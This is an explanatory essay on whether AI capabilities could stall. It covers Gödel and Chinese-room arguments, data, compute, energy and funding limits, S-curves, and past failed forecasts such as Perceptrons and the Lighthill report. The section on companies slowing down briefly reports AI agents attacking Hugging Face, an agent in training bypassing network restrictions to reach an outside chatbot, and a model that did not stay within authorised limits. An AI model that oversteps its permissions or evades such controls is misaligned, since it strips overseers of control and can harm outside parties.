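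Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, reasons as follows:

1. A machine works by definite rules, so it corresponds to a formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a formula G that it can't produce as true.
3. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. So no machine can do everything that a human mind can do.

An engineer could add G to the machine's axioms, but that would make a new machine with a new G. Lucas concludes that the mind always has "the last word".

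The weak point is step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows that G is true if the system is consistent, so a person must know that the machine is consistent before asserting G. Lucas discusses this objection, which he attributes to Hartley Rogers, along with Hilary Putnam's suggestion that people are inconsistent machines. He answers that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they drop when they notice them, and that we can reasonably take ourselves to be consistent. He may be right about people, but step 3 also requires us to know that the machine is consistent, and nobody could check this for a network with billions of adjustable numbers.

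Large language models fit the argument badly because they often contradict themselves. Lucas compares human contradictions to a machine's occasional malfunctions, but a chatbot that gets a sum wrong is usually running its program correctly. He insists that the theorem would still apply to a fallible machine that corrected itself. But to use the theorem against such a machine, we would have to know that it would eventually correct every contradiction.

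Even if the argument works, it limits performance only slightly. Lucas grants that machines may outdo people in nearly all respects, and he admits that the question they can't answer is rather trivial. His procedure even counts against the strict claim, since adding the axiom to any machine of this kind produces a slightly more capable one, which can prove everything the old one could and one thing more.

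Lucas also allows that a sufficiently complicated artificial system might begin "to have a mind of its own". He would then stop calling it a machine, but that choice of word doesn't prevent anyone from building it.

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose later defended a similar argument. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, if Lucas is right, nobody could build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans. That conclusion seems too broad. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) points out in *The Singularity* that Penrose thinks the brain is a mechanical system that depends on quantum processes no algorithm can reproduce. If so, engineers might build a device that used the same processes, which would still be AI even though it wouldn't be an ordinary computer.

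### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, John Searle (1980) imagines that he is locked in a room with a large stock of Chinese writing, though he knows no Chinese. People outside pass in a story and some questions about it, also in Chinese. An English rulebook tells him which symbols to pass back, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. Eventually he gets so good at following the rules, and the rules become so well written, that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

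Searle is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, and he still doesn't understand a word of the story. He concludes that running a program, whatever it is, can't be enough to produce understanding.

The most popular reply is that Searle is only one part of the system. Perhaps the whole system, including the rulebook and his notes, understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

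This answer is weaker than it sounds. A laptop can run a program that imitates an old games console, and the imitation console can run games that the laptop can't run directly. Similarly, a system that Searle ran in his head might have abilities that he lacks. He objects, reasonably, that his critics assume that the system understands. The laptop example doesn't prove that it does, only that we can't conclude that the system lacks understanding just because Searle lacks it.

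The strict claim doesn't depend on who is right in this dispute. By assumption, the room answers as well as a native speaker, and nothing in the story prevents someone from writing a rulebook that gives even better answers.

People sometimes argue that a system without understanding is bound to fail on unfamiliar problems. That would be a limit on capability, but they would need experiments to support it. Searle's Chinese room argument doesn't support it, because the room he imagines doesn't fail. To the question of whether a machine could think, Searle answers "obviously, yes", because he regards people as thinking machines. He adds that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours could think too, and that other kinds of chemistry might also work.

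### Systems too complex to model

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2022) argue that AI can never equal or exceed human intelligence. In the words of the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), it won't happen, "not by 2025, not ever". Jobst Landgrebe founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. They reason that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system, and that nobody can model such systems mathematically in a way that lets them operate inside a computer. The second edition (2025) keeps the same core argument.

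In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, William Rapaport (2023) replies that they have shown only that the task is impossible in practice with current mathematics. They haven't shown that it is logically impossible, or that no other kind of theory could succeed. This is a serious gap, because "never" covers all the mathematics anyone will ever invent.

The argument also depends on the premise that a machine could match human intelligence only by modelling the system that produces it. Chess is a counterexample for one narrow ability, since programs beat the best human players without modelling a grandmaster's brain. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that general intelligence is different, but they would have to show why.

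Even a faithful imitation of a brain might not need a model that predicts exactly what that brain will do. Forecasters can't predict the exact weather a month ahead because small errors in their measurements grow, yet a simulated atmosphere still produces realistic storms. Similarly, an artificial brain would only have to think competently, not predict what a particular person will think next week.

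### The argument from the brain

The simplest philosophical argument against a ceiling at today's level starts from the fact that brains are physical systems. They can do some things that the best AI can't yet do, such as learning a new job over several months through lasting changes in the brain. The laws of physics therefore allow a physical system to do these things. If engineers gave today's best AI this ability without taking anything comparable away, the system would be more capable.

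The brain shows that its abilities are physically possible, but not that people can build something with the same abilities, or at what cost, just as a bird shows that flight is possible but not how to build an aircraft. Nor does the brain show that a digital computer would be enough. Dreyfus accepted in 1965 that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical system that processes information. He denied that anyone could do this for the brain in practice, because nobody knew the equations and solving them for even the simplest reaction would take far too long. Penrose denies that a digital computer could simulate the brain even in principle.

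Dreyfus accepted the most important part of the argument, that people could in principle construct "an artificial embodied agent" from components sufficiently like those of a human being. Anthony Oettinger quotes him on this in the preface to Dreyfus's 1972 book. A critic who accepts this can still be pessimistic about computers, but can't say that AI in general has reached its limit.

Chalmers offers a more ambitious version, which he calls the emulation argument. He reasons that the brain is a machine, that we will be able to emulate it (simulate its workings closely enough to reproduce roughly the same behaviour), and that such an emulation would be human-level AI. He defines intelligence by behaviour here to set aside Searle's worry about understanding.

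The second premise is the hardest to defend because it is a forecast about technology. Chalmers allows centuries for it to come true. Someone could also reject the first premise and hold that the mind depends on something nonphysical. That would be a reason to expect a permanent difference between people and machines, but it wouldn't show that machines had finished improving.

Chalmers also considers "defeaters", his word for anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. His examples are disinclination, active prevention, and disasters such as a nuclear war. Any of these, like the slowdown Amodei asked for, could make the stall claim true without making a better machine impossible.

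Chalmers accepts that physics must impose some limit too, but he thinks human brains are unlikely to be close to it. One reason to agree is that brains, unlike data centres, have to fit inside a skull and run on food. In 2010 he thought the biggest bottleneck was software, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

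He also takes seriously the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 argument for very rapid progress. A machine more intelligent than any person would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Optimists who rely on this argument need to show that the improvements won't shrink too quickly, because the process could level off if each generation were much harder to improve than the last.

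### Why would the limit be here?

AI could keep improving forever without reaching human level. Suppose a system starts 100 points below human level on some scale and halves the gap every year. It will be 50 points below after one year, 25 after two and about 0.1 after ten, but it will never catch up. So Landgrebe and Smith could be right that machines will never match human intelligence, and the strict claim that AI can't become more capable than it is now could still prove false within a year.

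Dreyfus is unusual in having said where the limit was. He quoted Paul Armer of RAND, who wrote that even if machines faced an upper bound, there was "no evidence that it is located close" to the machines of the time. Dreyfus answered that "the boundary is near", and in 1972 he called further significant progress "extremely unlikely".

But his philosophical argument didn't show where the boundary was. When he introduced the argument in 1965, he claimed only that a boundary exists, "near or far off". He inferred that it was near from the slow progress of the previous few years. That slow progress was evidence about the programs of the early 1960s, and a similar slowdown today would be evidence mainly about current methods.

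His 1965 paper also includes a table of intelligent activities and the kinds of program that suit them. The entry is "None" for guessing riddles, translating natural language in context and recognising distorted patterns. AI systems now do all three, often well. A present-day follower of Dreyfus could move the boundary to just beyond what current models can do, but would need a reason for the new position that doesn't depend on those models' abilities.

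## Could shortages of data, computing power or money stop progress?

Resource limits alone could justify expecting AI to stall, without a theorem or a theory of the mind. AI developers have been increasing their use of several resources far faster than most industries ever grow, and that can't go on for long. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) gives figures from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, a yearly survey of the field. The compute used to train notable models doubles about every five months (growing about 5.3 times a year), the datasets for language models about every eight months (2.8 times), and the electrical power for training about every year (2 times). If these rates fall to ordinary industrial levels and nothing makes up the difference, AI could stall before anyone reaches the limit of what machines can do.

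### How much text is left?

Pretraining uses mostly human writing, and the supply of it is limited. In *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated the stock of useful public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

A rough calculation gives a date near the start of that range. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, a twentieth of the estimated stock. Datasets that grow by a factor of 2.8 each year grow twentyfold in just under three years, so a developer that kept up this pace would use up the stock in early 2027. A stock of 1,000 trillion tokens would last only about 14 months longer.

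Forecasts of this kind have been pushed back before. In 2022, an earlier version of the same study forecast that high-quality text would run out before 2026. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages work about as well for training as books and edited articles, and that a model can usefully train on the same text several times. The 2024 estimate already accounts for both findings, so they aren't reasons to expect a later date.

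Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. In November 2026, the panel concluded that scaling is running short of new, high-quality data and that compute for frontier models costs too much, according to *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026).

Developers can get around part of the data shortage by having models produce their own training material. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek did this by applying reinforcement learning to an existing model's own answers to hard problems. He also mentions language models that learned chess from weak players' games and came to play at a higher level than any game they had trained on, so the quality of the data doesn't strictly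 cap the quality of the model.

But reinforcement learning works best on answers that a program can check, and no program can reliably tell a good eulogy or legal strategy from a mediocre one. A shortage of human text would probably slow progress most on tasks like these.

### Chips, memory and electricity

The largest training runs can't keep growing faster than the world's supply of AI chips. If the largest run grows fivefold a year while total AI computing power only triples, a run that uses 2 percent of the total today would need all of it in less than eight years. Growth would have to slow well before then, because companies also need chips to serve customers and run experiments. After that, training could grow only as fast as chip production, and one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips.

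Chip sales are still growing quickly. *Warum CoreWeave, IREN und Nebius nach NVIDIAs Finanzierungs-Entwarnung wieder absacken* reports that quarterly revenue at Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, rose 103 percent in a year to $115.8 billion. A dollar also buys more computing power each year, so the computing power sold grows faster than revenue.

Memory is a separate bottleneck. To produce each token, a chip has to read a large part of the network's numbers from memory, which often takes longer than the calculations themselves. AI chips therefore use a special kind of fast memory, which only three large manufacturers produce in quantity, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Long chains of thought make the problem worse, because the model stores information about every earlier token.

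Electricity may be harder to expand than either, since it depends on power plants, grid connections and local consent. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) puts the power capacity of all AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, about as much as New York State uses at peak demand. If the power used by a training run doubled every year, it would grow from one gigawatt today to 32 in five years, more than the capacity of all today's AI data centres combined. More efficient chips and longer runs at lower power would reduce that number, but probably not by enough to keep the trend going for a decade.

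The public may also refuse to have data centres nearby. Constantin reports that American voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. Khaleej Times' *Global AI stocks sink as Nvidia CEO's exit deepens sector selloff* (2026) adds that Democrats swept the midterm elections, including in states opposed to new data centres, and that investors feared tighter regulation would slow construction. Companies can build elsewhere, but moving takes time, and a stall of a few years would be enough for the claim to hold.

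### Who pays, and for how long?

According to Carlini, the most expensive language model of 2019 cost a few tens of thousands of dollars to train, and five years later the largest training runs cost a few tens of millions. That is a thousandfold increase, or about fourfold a year. At that rate, the cost would go from $1 billion to about $1 trillion in another five years. No company could pay that, so spending on the largest runs will soon have to grow more slowly, even if investors stay enthusiastic.

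Funding for AI may not keep growing. Carlini compares AI to the American space programme, whose share of the federal budget grew about fortyfold in seven years and then halved in the next five. Taxpayers had asked what they were getting for their money, and investors can ask the same about AI. The AI100 panel says that "AI is not yet paying its way".

Lenders are already more cautious. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) reports that AI-related borrowing passed $500 billion in 2026, and that OpenAI could spend up to $45 billion more than it brings in this year, a shortfall about 80 percent larger than it had forecast. The companies in the most trouble are the "neoclouds", which borrow to buy chips and rent them out. CNA's *Nvidia turmoil marks the end of easy money for the AI trade* reports that one of them, CoreWeave, issued bonds in June at a yield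 of 9.625 percent, and that investors wanted nearly 15 percent to hold them after Nvidia lost its chief executive in November.

In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) argues that investors have finally noticed how bad the economics of generative AI are. He points out that many AI companies depend on Nvidia's financing and warns that Anthropic's sale of shares could be at risk. He has been predicting financial trouble since August 2023 and admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected.

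Investors were still willing to fund at least one AI company six days after he published that post, when Anthropic's shares began trading. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised more than $107 billion, including through a private sale to firms such as Google and Nvidia. According to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026), Anthropic spent about $5 billion on computing in the third quarter, so the money would cover more than five years at that rate. That spending is growing, but so is revenue, which reached almost $17 billion in the same quarter.

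The credit squeeze also affects some firms more than others. CNA reports that large companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft can pay for data centres largely from their own cash flow. If lenders stop funding the neoclouds, the AI industry will grow more slowly and fewer firms will control it, but the largest training runs could continue.

Pressure to make a profit could stall progress, as Anthropic's spending illustrates. Világgazdaság reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and that only 27 percent of it went on serving paid use. The rest went on training, research, free users and other costs. A company that needed to make a profit quickly could cut much of that and keep selling the models it already has. Its profits would rise that year, but its next model would be delayed or never released.

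### Diminishing returns in numbers

Suppose the money keeps coming. Each extra dollar still buys less than the one before, and researchers have measured this most carefully for prediction error, which is low when a model gives high probability to the text that actually comes next. Some error is unavoidable because a sentence can continue in many ways. The remainder is called reducible error, and it falls slowly as compute grows:

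reducible error = k × (compute)^(−0.15)

Here k is a constant, and the exponent is close to a value that follows from work at DeepMind by Hoffmann and colleagues (2022). To halve the reducible error, a developer needs 2^(1/0.15), or about 100, times as much compute. Halving it again takes another hundredfold increase, for a total of about 10,000 times the original amount.

Better training methods can partly make up for limited computing power. A method that gets the same result from a third of the compute is like having three times as much compute. The table is based on the assumptions that compute grows fivefold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year.

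| What improves | Reducible error after one year | Time to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 79% of the original | 2.9 years |
| Algorithms only | 85% | 4.2 years |
| Both | 67% | 1.7 years |

The middle row shows what might happen if money or electricity ran out and compute stopped growing. Progress would continue at about 40 percent of its earlier pace, so three years would bring slightly more improvement than one year used to. That is just too much to count as a stall under the definition suggested at the start, "less improvement in the next three years than in the last one". But researchers need compute to test new methods, so algorithms would probably improve more slowly too. If their efficiency grew less than about 2.5 times a year, progress would be slow enough to count as a stall. A freeze in compute could therefore plausibly cause a stall by this definition, though it wouldn't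 stop progress.

These figures are only illustrative, and prediction error is not the same as capability. A small improvement in prediction can let a model do much more useful work, because a single mistake can ruin a long task. But the improvement may not help at all if the model has only become better at predicting things nobody asks about.

In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord calculates a starker figure, that halving the error takes about a million times as much compute. He uses an older formula with an exponent of about −0.05. Most of the difference arises because this formula doesn't separate out the unavoidable error. But Ord's broader point holds for both formulas: AI has improved impressively because companies increased their spending enormously, and the method itself uses the money inefficiently.

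Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who sat on the AI100 panel, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that a model's size matters less than it used to. Newer small models often beat much larger old ones. For example, a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion adjustable numbers outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion and came out only seven months earlier.

This suggests a shortage of chips needn't stop progress if methods keep improving. But Llama 3 also trained on about four times as much text as Falcon, so part of its gain came from having more text, which is now running short.

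The AI100 panel agrees with Hooker about where progress will come from. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists as the panel's first main finding that limits on data and compute are "shifting the frontier toward reasoning and inference-time compute". This is a modest version of the method claim, in which one way of improving models is becoming less effective while others take over.

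A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over millions of users, but inference costs money every time a model writes a long chain of thought. Inference also needs the same chips, memory and electricity as training, so the shift to inference makes good use of these scarce resources but doesn't end the shortage.

### Where does an S-curve bend?

Growth in a single technology usually follows an S-curve. It starts slowly, speeds up, and then levels off as the technology nears its limits. Many sceptics argue that AI must do the same, and for any one method they are probably right. But it is hard to tell where on the curve we are.

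A common formula for an S-curve is

y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where K is the ceiling, m is the date of the midpoint and r sets the speed. Early on, y is very close to K × e^(−rm) × e^(rt). The ceiling and the midpoint appear only multiplied together, so a low ceiling that is near looks almost the same as a high one that is far away. The table compares two invented technologies with r = 1.

| Year | Ceiling of 100, midpoint in year 5 | Ceiling of 1,000, midpoint in year 7.3 |
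|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 12 | 13 |
| 4 | 27 | 36 |
| 6 | 73 | 214 |
| 10 | 99 | 937 |

For the first three years, measurement errors of about a tenth would make the two technologies hard to tell apart. Yet one eventually gets almost ten times as far as the other. So neither the optimists' evidence of rapid growth nor the sceptics' point that all S-curves bend shows how high the ceiling is.

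People usually reply that engineers can switch to a new technology when progress on the old one slows. Carlini gives the example of computers, which first ran on vacuum tubes. Physics made it impossible to fit a million tubes into a square inch, but engineers invented the transistor, and computers kept improving for decades. Developers of language models have already made one such switch, from larger pretraining runs to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

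However, the next curve may not arrive on time. Carlini suggests that reinforcement learning may have been a one-off trick, or that each further trick will be harder to find than the last. We also tend to remember the cases where a successor appeared. Passenger aircraft moved from propellers to jets in the 1950s, but airliners today fly no faster than the early jets did. Engineers knew how to build faster ones. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound until 2003, but it was noisy and expensive, and nobody replaced it.

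Carlini, writing a week before he joined Anthropic, expects something to get in the way of exponential growth but says he has "no earthly idea" what it will be. He points out that towers and balloons can't reach the Moon for known physical reasons, and that nobody has found a comparable limit on language models. Sceptics can still predict a plateau, but they can't say with any confidence where it will be.

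### When companies choose to slow down

Progress can also slow because developers decide to wait. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) says its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. A month later it paused training again after an agent in a training run got around network restrictions and queried an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

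OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. This control problem didn't stop OpenAI from releasing the more capable GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November.

Anthropic slowed down without an incident prompting it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). More than 100 technical employees are moving to safety projects. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* adds that smaller research projects are continuing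 and that Amodei will extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January.

Anthropic gave safety as its reason for the delay, and technical trouble is unlikely to have been the real one. The company had released Claude Fable 5.2 only three weeks before announcing the delay, and METR had just found that Anthropic's models were improving quickly. Money may have made the decision easier, since Világgazdaság suggests that a slower pace could improve the company's profits.

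A six-week delay is far too short to count as a stall, but Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei considers it substantial, because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. This small gap also means that one company can't slow the whole field for long, since its rivals would overtake it.

Regulation could have a larger effect. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using an advanced new model to help develop a more powerful one. If a new generation normally took six months and all work on it stopped for another three, progress would slow by a third. Stricter rules could stall progress for years, even without a technical limit.

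### How likely is a stall?

In *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, Landymore quotes Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, as saying that there is "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall", and that this could cause a financial crash. In the same interview, Bengio called stalling "a minority scenario" and said continued progress was more likely.

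Bengio also chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped write. It treats three paths to 2030 as plausible. Progress could slow or level off because of bottlenecks such as data and energy, continue at its current rate, or speed up sharply if AI begins to accelerate AI research. The report doesn't estimate how likely each path is.

Ord expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027, according to a 2026 discussion of his work on the Effective Altruism Forum. If Epoch's index rose by 7 points a year instead of 14, he would be right, but progress would not have slowed enough to meet the stall threshold. The AI100 panel expects the next five years to surprise us as much as the last five did, provided that the current pace continues. That condition excludes most of the problems in this section, so the panel isn't forecasting that progress won't stall.

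People in the industry are more pessimistic about its finances. The technology newsletter Newcomer polled the audience at its AI conference in autumn 2026, and 80 percent of those who answered thought the industry was in a bubble, likely to deflate in 2027 or later. Even if they are right, AI may not stall, because a crash in share prices doesn't always stop the technology. The Nasdaq index lost more than three-quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002, but people kept connecting to the internet, at higher speeds, throughout.

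## How have earlier claims of a limit turned out?

People have been predicting the end of progress in AI since the 1960s, while others have predicted that machines would soon be able to do everything. Many of their deadlines have passed. Dreyfus's 1972 view that further significant progress was extremely unlikely was wrong. Some other pessimists had better evidence, including theorems, and their mistakes are more instructive.

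### The perceptron

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built a machine called the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks. As Olazaran (1991) describes in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, it had a square grid of 400 light sensors connected to 512 intermediate units, each of which took signals from at most 40 sensors. Those connections were fixed, and only the last layer could learn, by adjusting the weights on the signals to its eight output units. Each output unit added up its weighted signals and switched on if the total exceeded a threshold.

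Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studied the limits of such machines in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). The best-known example is "exclusive-or", in which the output should switch on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose that the inputs have weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold is θ. The four cases require:

- neither input on: 0 ≤ θ
- only the first on: w₁ > θ
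- only the second on: w₂ > θ
- both on: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the second and third lines gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ isn't negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last line. So no weights work, however long the training.

One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This "hidden" unit switches on only when both inputs are on, and its signal to the output has a weight of −2. If each input has a weight of 1 and the output's threshold is 0.5, the network gets every case right.

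| First input | Second input | Hidden unit | Total at the output | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

The book's main theorems are about larger versions of such problems. One is parity, or telling whether the number of active sensors is odd or even. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can do this only if at least one intermediate unit is connected to every sensor. In Rosenblatt's machine, that unit would have needed 400 connections instead of 40, though the design was meant to combine many small, local views. They proved a similar result about telling whether a figure is all in one piece. An ordinary computer program does both easily.

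Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied that people can't do these things at a glance either, since nobody can see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. He also called the one-layer machine only a "temporary handhold" on the way to networks with several layers. Minsky and Papert had no theorem ruling out such networks. They offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and said that finding out whether they were right was an important research problem.

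Many researchers nevertheless took the book as proof that neural networks had no future. In *One AI or Many?* (1988), Papert concedes that he and Minsky had demonstrated "something much less than this". He admits to some hostility and to wanting to keep money and effort out of applications he saw as misleading. But he mainly blames the field's habit of looking for a single mechanism behind all intelligence, which led researchers to read a precise account of what one network couldn't do as a verdict on all of them.

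Olazaran's *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996) attributes that verdict to the rise of symbolic AI, the rival approach that used explicit rules. Its supporters were gaining control of the field's money and institutions, and they benefited if there seemed to be no alternative. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon cited the absence of competing theories as evidence for their own.

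This explains how an intuition came to be treated as a theorem, but it doesn't fully explain why research on neural networks declined. Olazaran's interviews show that the problems began before the book came out. Charles Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute knew that more layers would help but couldn't find a way to train them, and in about 1966 it switched to building a robot. Olazaran argues that technical superiority can't explain why one side wins a scientific dispute, because the dispute itself decides what counts as superior. That seems too strong here, since winning the argument wouldn't have given Rosen a training method. Hardware was another obstacle. A comment on *The Perceptron Controversy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that building large networks twenty years earlier would have required more silicon than anyone could afford.

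The missing method, backpropagation, became widely known in 1986. It works backwards from a network's error to find how much each weight in every layer contributed, then adjusts them all. Papert describes a network that learned exclusive-or this way after 2,232 repetitions of a training cycle, which he thought slow and laborious. In a new edition of their book in 1988, he and Minsky predicted that networks trained by backpropagation would not scale up, but today's language models are trained that way. Their theorems still hold, but both of their guesses about networks with more layers were wrong.

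### The Lighthill report

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, for an outsider's view of AI. He spent two months reading and consulting researchers. In the survey that opens the *Lighthill Report* (1973), by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, he concluded that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised.

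Lighthill singled out one general cause, the "combinatorial explosion". A program with ten options at every step has to check a million plans to look six steps ahead and a billion to look nine, so a computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further. Lighthill wrote that in automatic theorem proving this growth was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". He found that programs did well only when people had built in a lot of knowledge about a particular problem, such as working out the structure of a chemical from its mass spectrum.

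He called recognising handwritten characters "completely out of reach" and said that large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted". He saw almost no hope that robots would approach human hand-eye coordination.

Several people have questioned how independent and thorough Lighthill was. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) shows that the council gave him a "preliminary steer". The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) adds that the council seemed worried about the cost of the American computers that the AI groups in Edinburgh and Sussex wanted. The AI pioneer John McCarthy pointed out in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill listed many authors but no specific papers. These criticisms are relevant to whether the report was fair, but they don't show that its conclusions were wrong.

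For some years, Lighthill's pessimistic report on AI proved largely right. An overview published with the survey by Lighthill and colleagues describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. The next attempt at a major programme came only after a meeting in September 1982. Robotics funding fell in the United States too. Lighthill's report probably caused some of the slowdown it seemed to predict, since it deprived researchers of the money they would have needed to prove him wrong. But the obstacles were real, and the optimists' predictions were much less accurate than his. Scientists had written to him in 1972 that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000.

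Lighthill's most careful forecast was about programs that could teach by conversing with a pupil. He said that the 1970s were "not the right decade" to start work on them, and he seems to have been right. His undated forecast about handwriting was wrong. By the late 1990s, banks were using neural networks that LeCun had helped develop to read handwritten cheques. The combinatorial explosion was still real, but a network that learns from examples doesn't have to search through every combination.

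### "Deep learning is hitting a wall"

Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. In March 2022, Gary Marcus argued in a *Nautilus* magazine essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, that bigger networks were getting better at predicting text but not at understanding it. He pointed out that the scaling laws were only observed regularities, like the steady shrinking of transistors, and suggested that they might already be starting to fail.

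That suggestion looked wrong a year later, when GPT-4 came out and was far better than its predecessor. The gains from larger pretraining runs did eventually shrink, but by then AI companies had found other ways to improve their models.

The essay makes few predictions precise enough to score, but Marcus soon made some. In December 2022 he predicted that GPT-4 would still make things up fluently and reason unreliably about the physical world and mathematics. Both predictions held. For example, GPT-4 couldn't reliably multiply three-digit numbers. In March 2024 he predicted that the year would bring seven to ten models at about GPT-4's level, no robust solution to hallucinations, and no massive advance. Several companies caught up with GPT-4, and hallucinations persisted. But the prediction of no massive advance looks wrong, because the first reasoning models raised the best score on Epoch's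 index by 16 points between February and December.

Marcus has been better at predicting which flaws would last than at predicting how fast the models would improve. Lasting flaws are easy to mistake for slow progress, because a model that still invents references doesn't look like much of an advance, even if it can now do several hours of programming.

He has since argued that systems that write and run their own code are the hybrids of networks and symbols he had always wanted. His claim to vindication is fairer than most, because he called for hybrids in advance. But if these systems count as hybrids, the wall he described applied only to networks without tools, and companies got past it fairly quickly.

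His boldest predictions are still unresolved. In 2022 he offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AI would not reach AGI by 2029, and proposed five tests, including cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen and reliably writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.

### Orion and GPT-5

In November 2024 the technology site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some employees said it wasn't reliably better at writing code. Two days later Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start his own company, as saying that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Since Sutskever had done as much as anyone to promote scaling, many people concluded that AI had reached a limit.

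The report about Orion was accurate. OpenAI released the model in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, at 15 to 30 times the price of GPT-4o, and stopped offering it to developers within months. Sutskever had said that the field was returning to an age of discovery in which everybody was looking for the next thing to scale. He hadn't said that AI would stop improving, and his new company's stated aim was to build superintelligence.

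OpenAI had already released a preview of its first reasoning model two months before the Orion report. About six weeks after the report, it announced the reasoning model o3, which scored 75.7 percent on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 5 percent for GPT-4o. It was reasonable to take the news about Orion as evidence against larger pretraining runs, but people who expected AI as a whole to stall were proved wrong before the end of the year.

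GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025 for somewhat different reasons. The software that was supposed to send hard questions to the reasoning version malfunctioned on launch day, so many users got weaker answers than they should have. The name also led people to compare the release with the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On Epoch's index, GPT-5 was 24 points above GPT-4, but only seven above o1, which had come out eight months earlier. Each new model looks like a small step when companies release them every few months.

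That gain of seven points in eight months was about a third slower than the index's average pace between o1 and November 2026, so the critics had noticed a real slowdown. But over the next fifteen months the index rose nearly twice as fast. GPT-5 was also a poor test of whether bigger training runs still helped, because by Epoch's estimate OpenAI used less compute to train it than to train GPT-4.5.

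### Forecasts that were too optimistic

Optimists have a long record of wrong predictions too. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Machines could not do this by 1985 and still cannot. He had earlier forecast a computer chess champion within ten years, but it took forty, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Early programs did well at logic and puzzles, which people find hard, so it was natural to assume that programs would soon manage things people find easy, such as recognising a face or picking up a cup.

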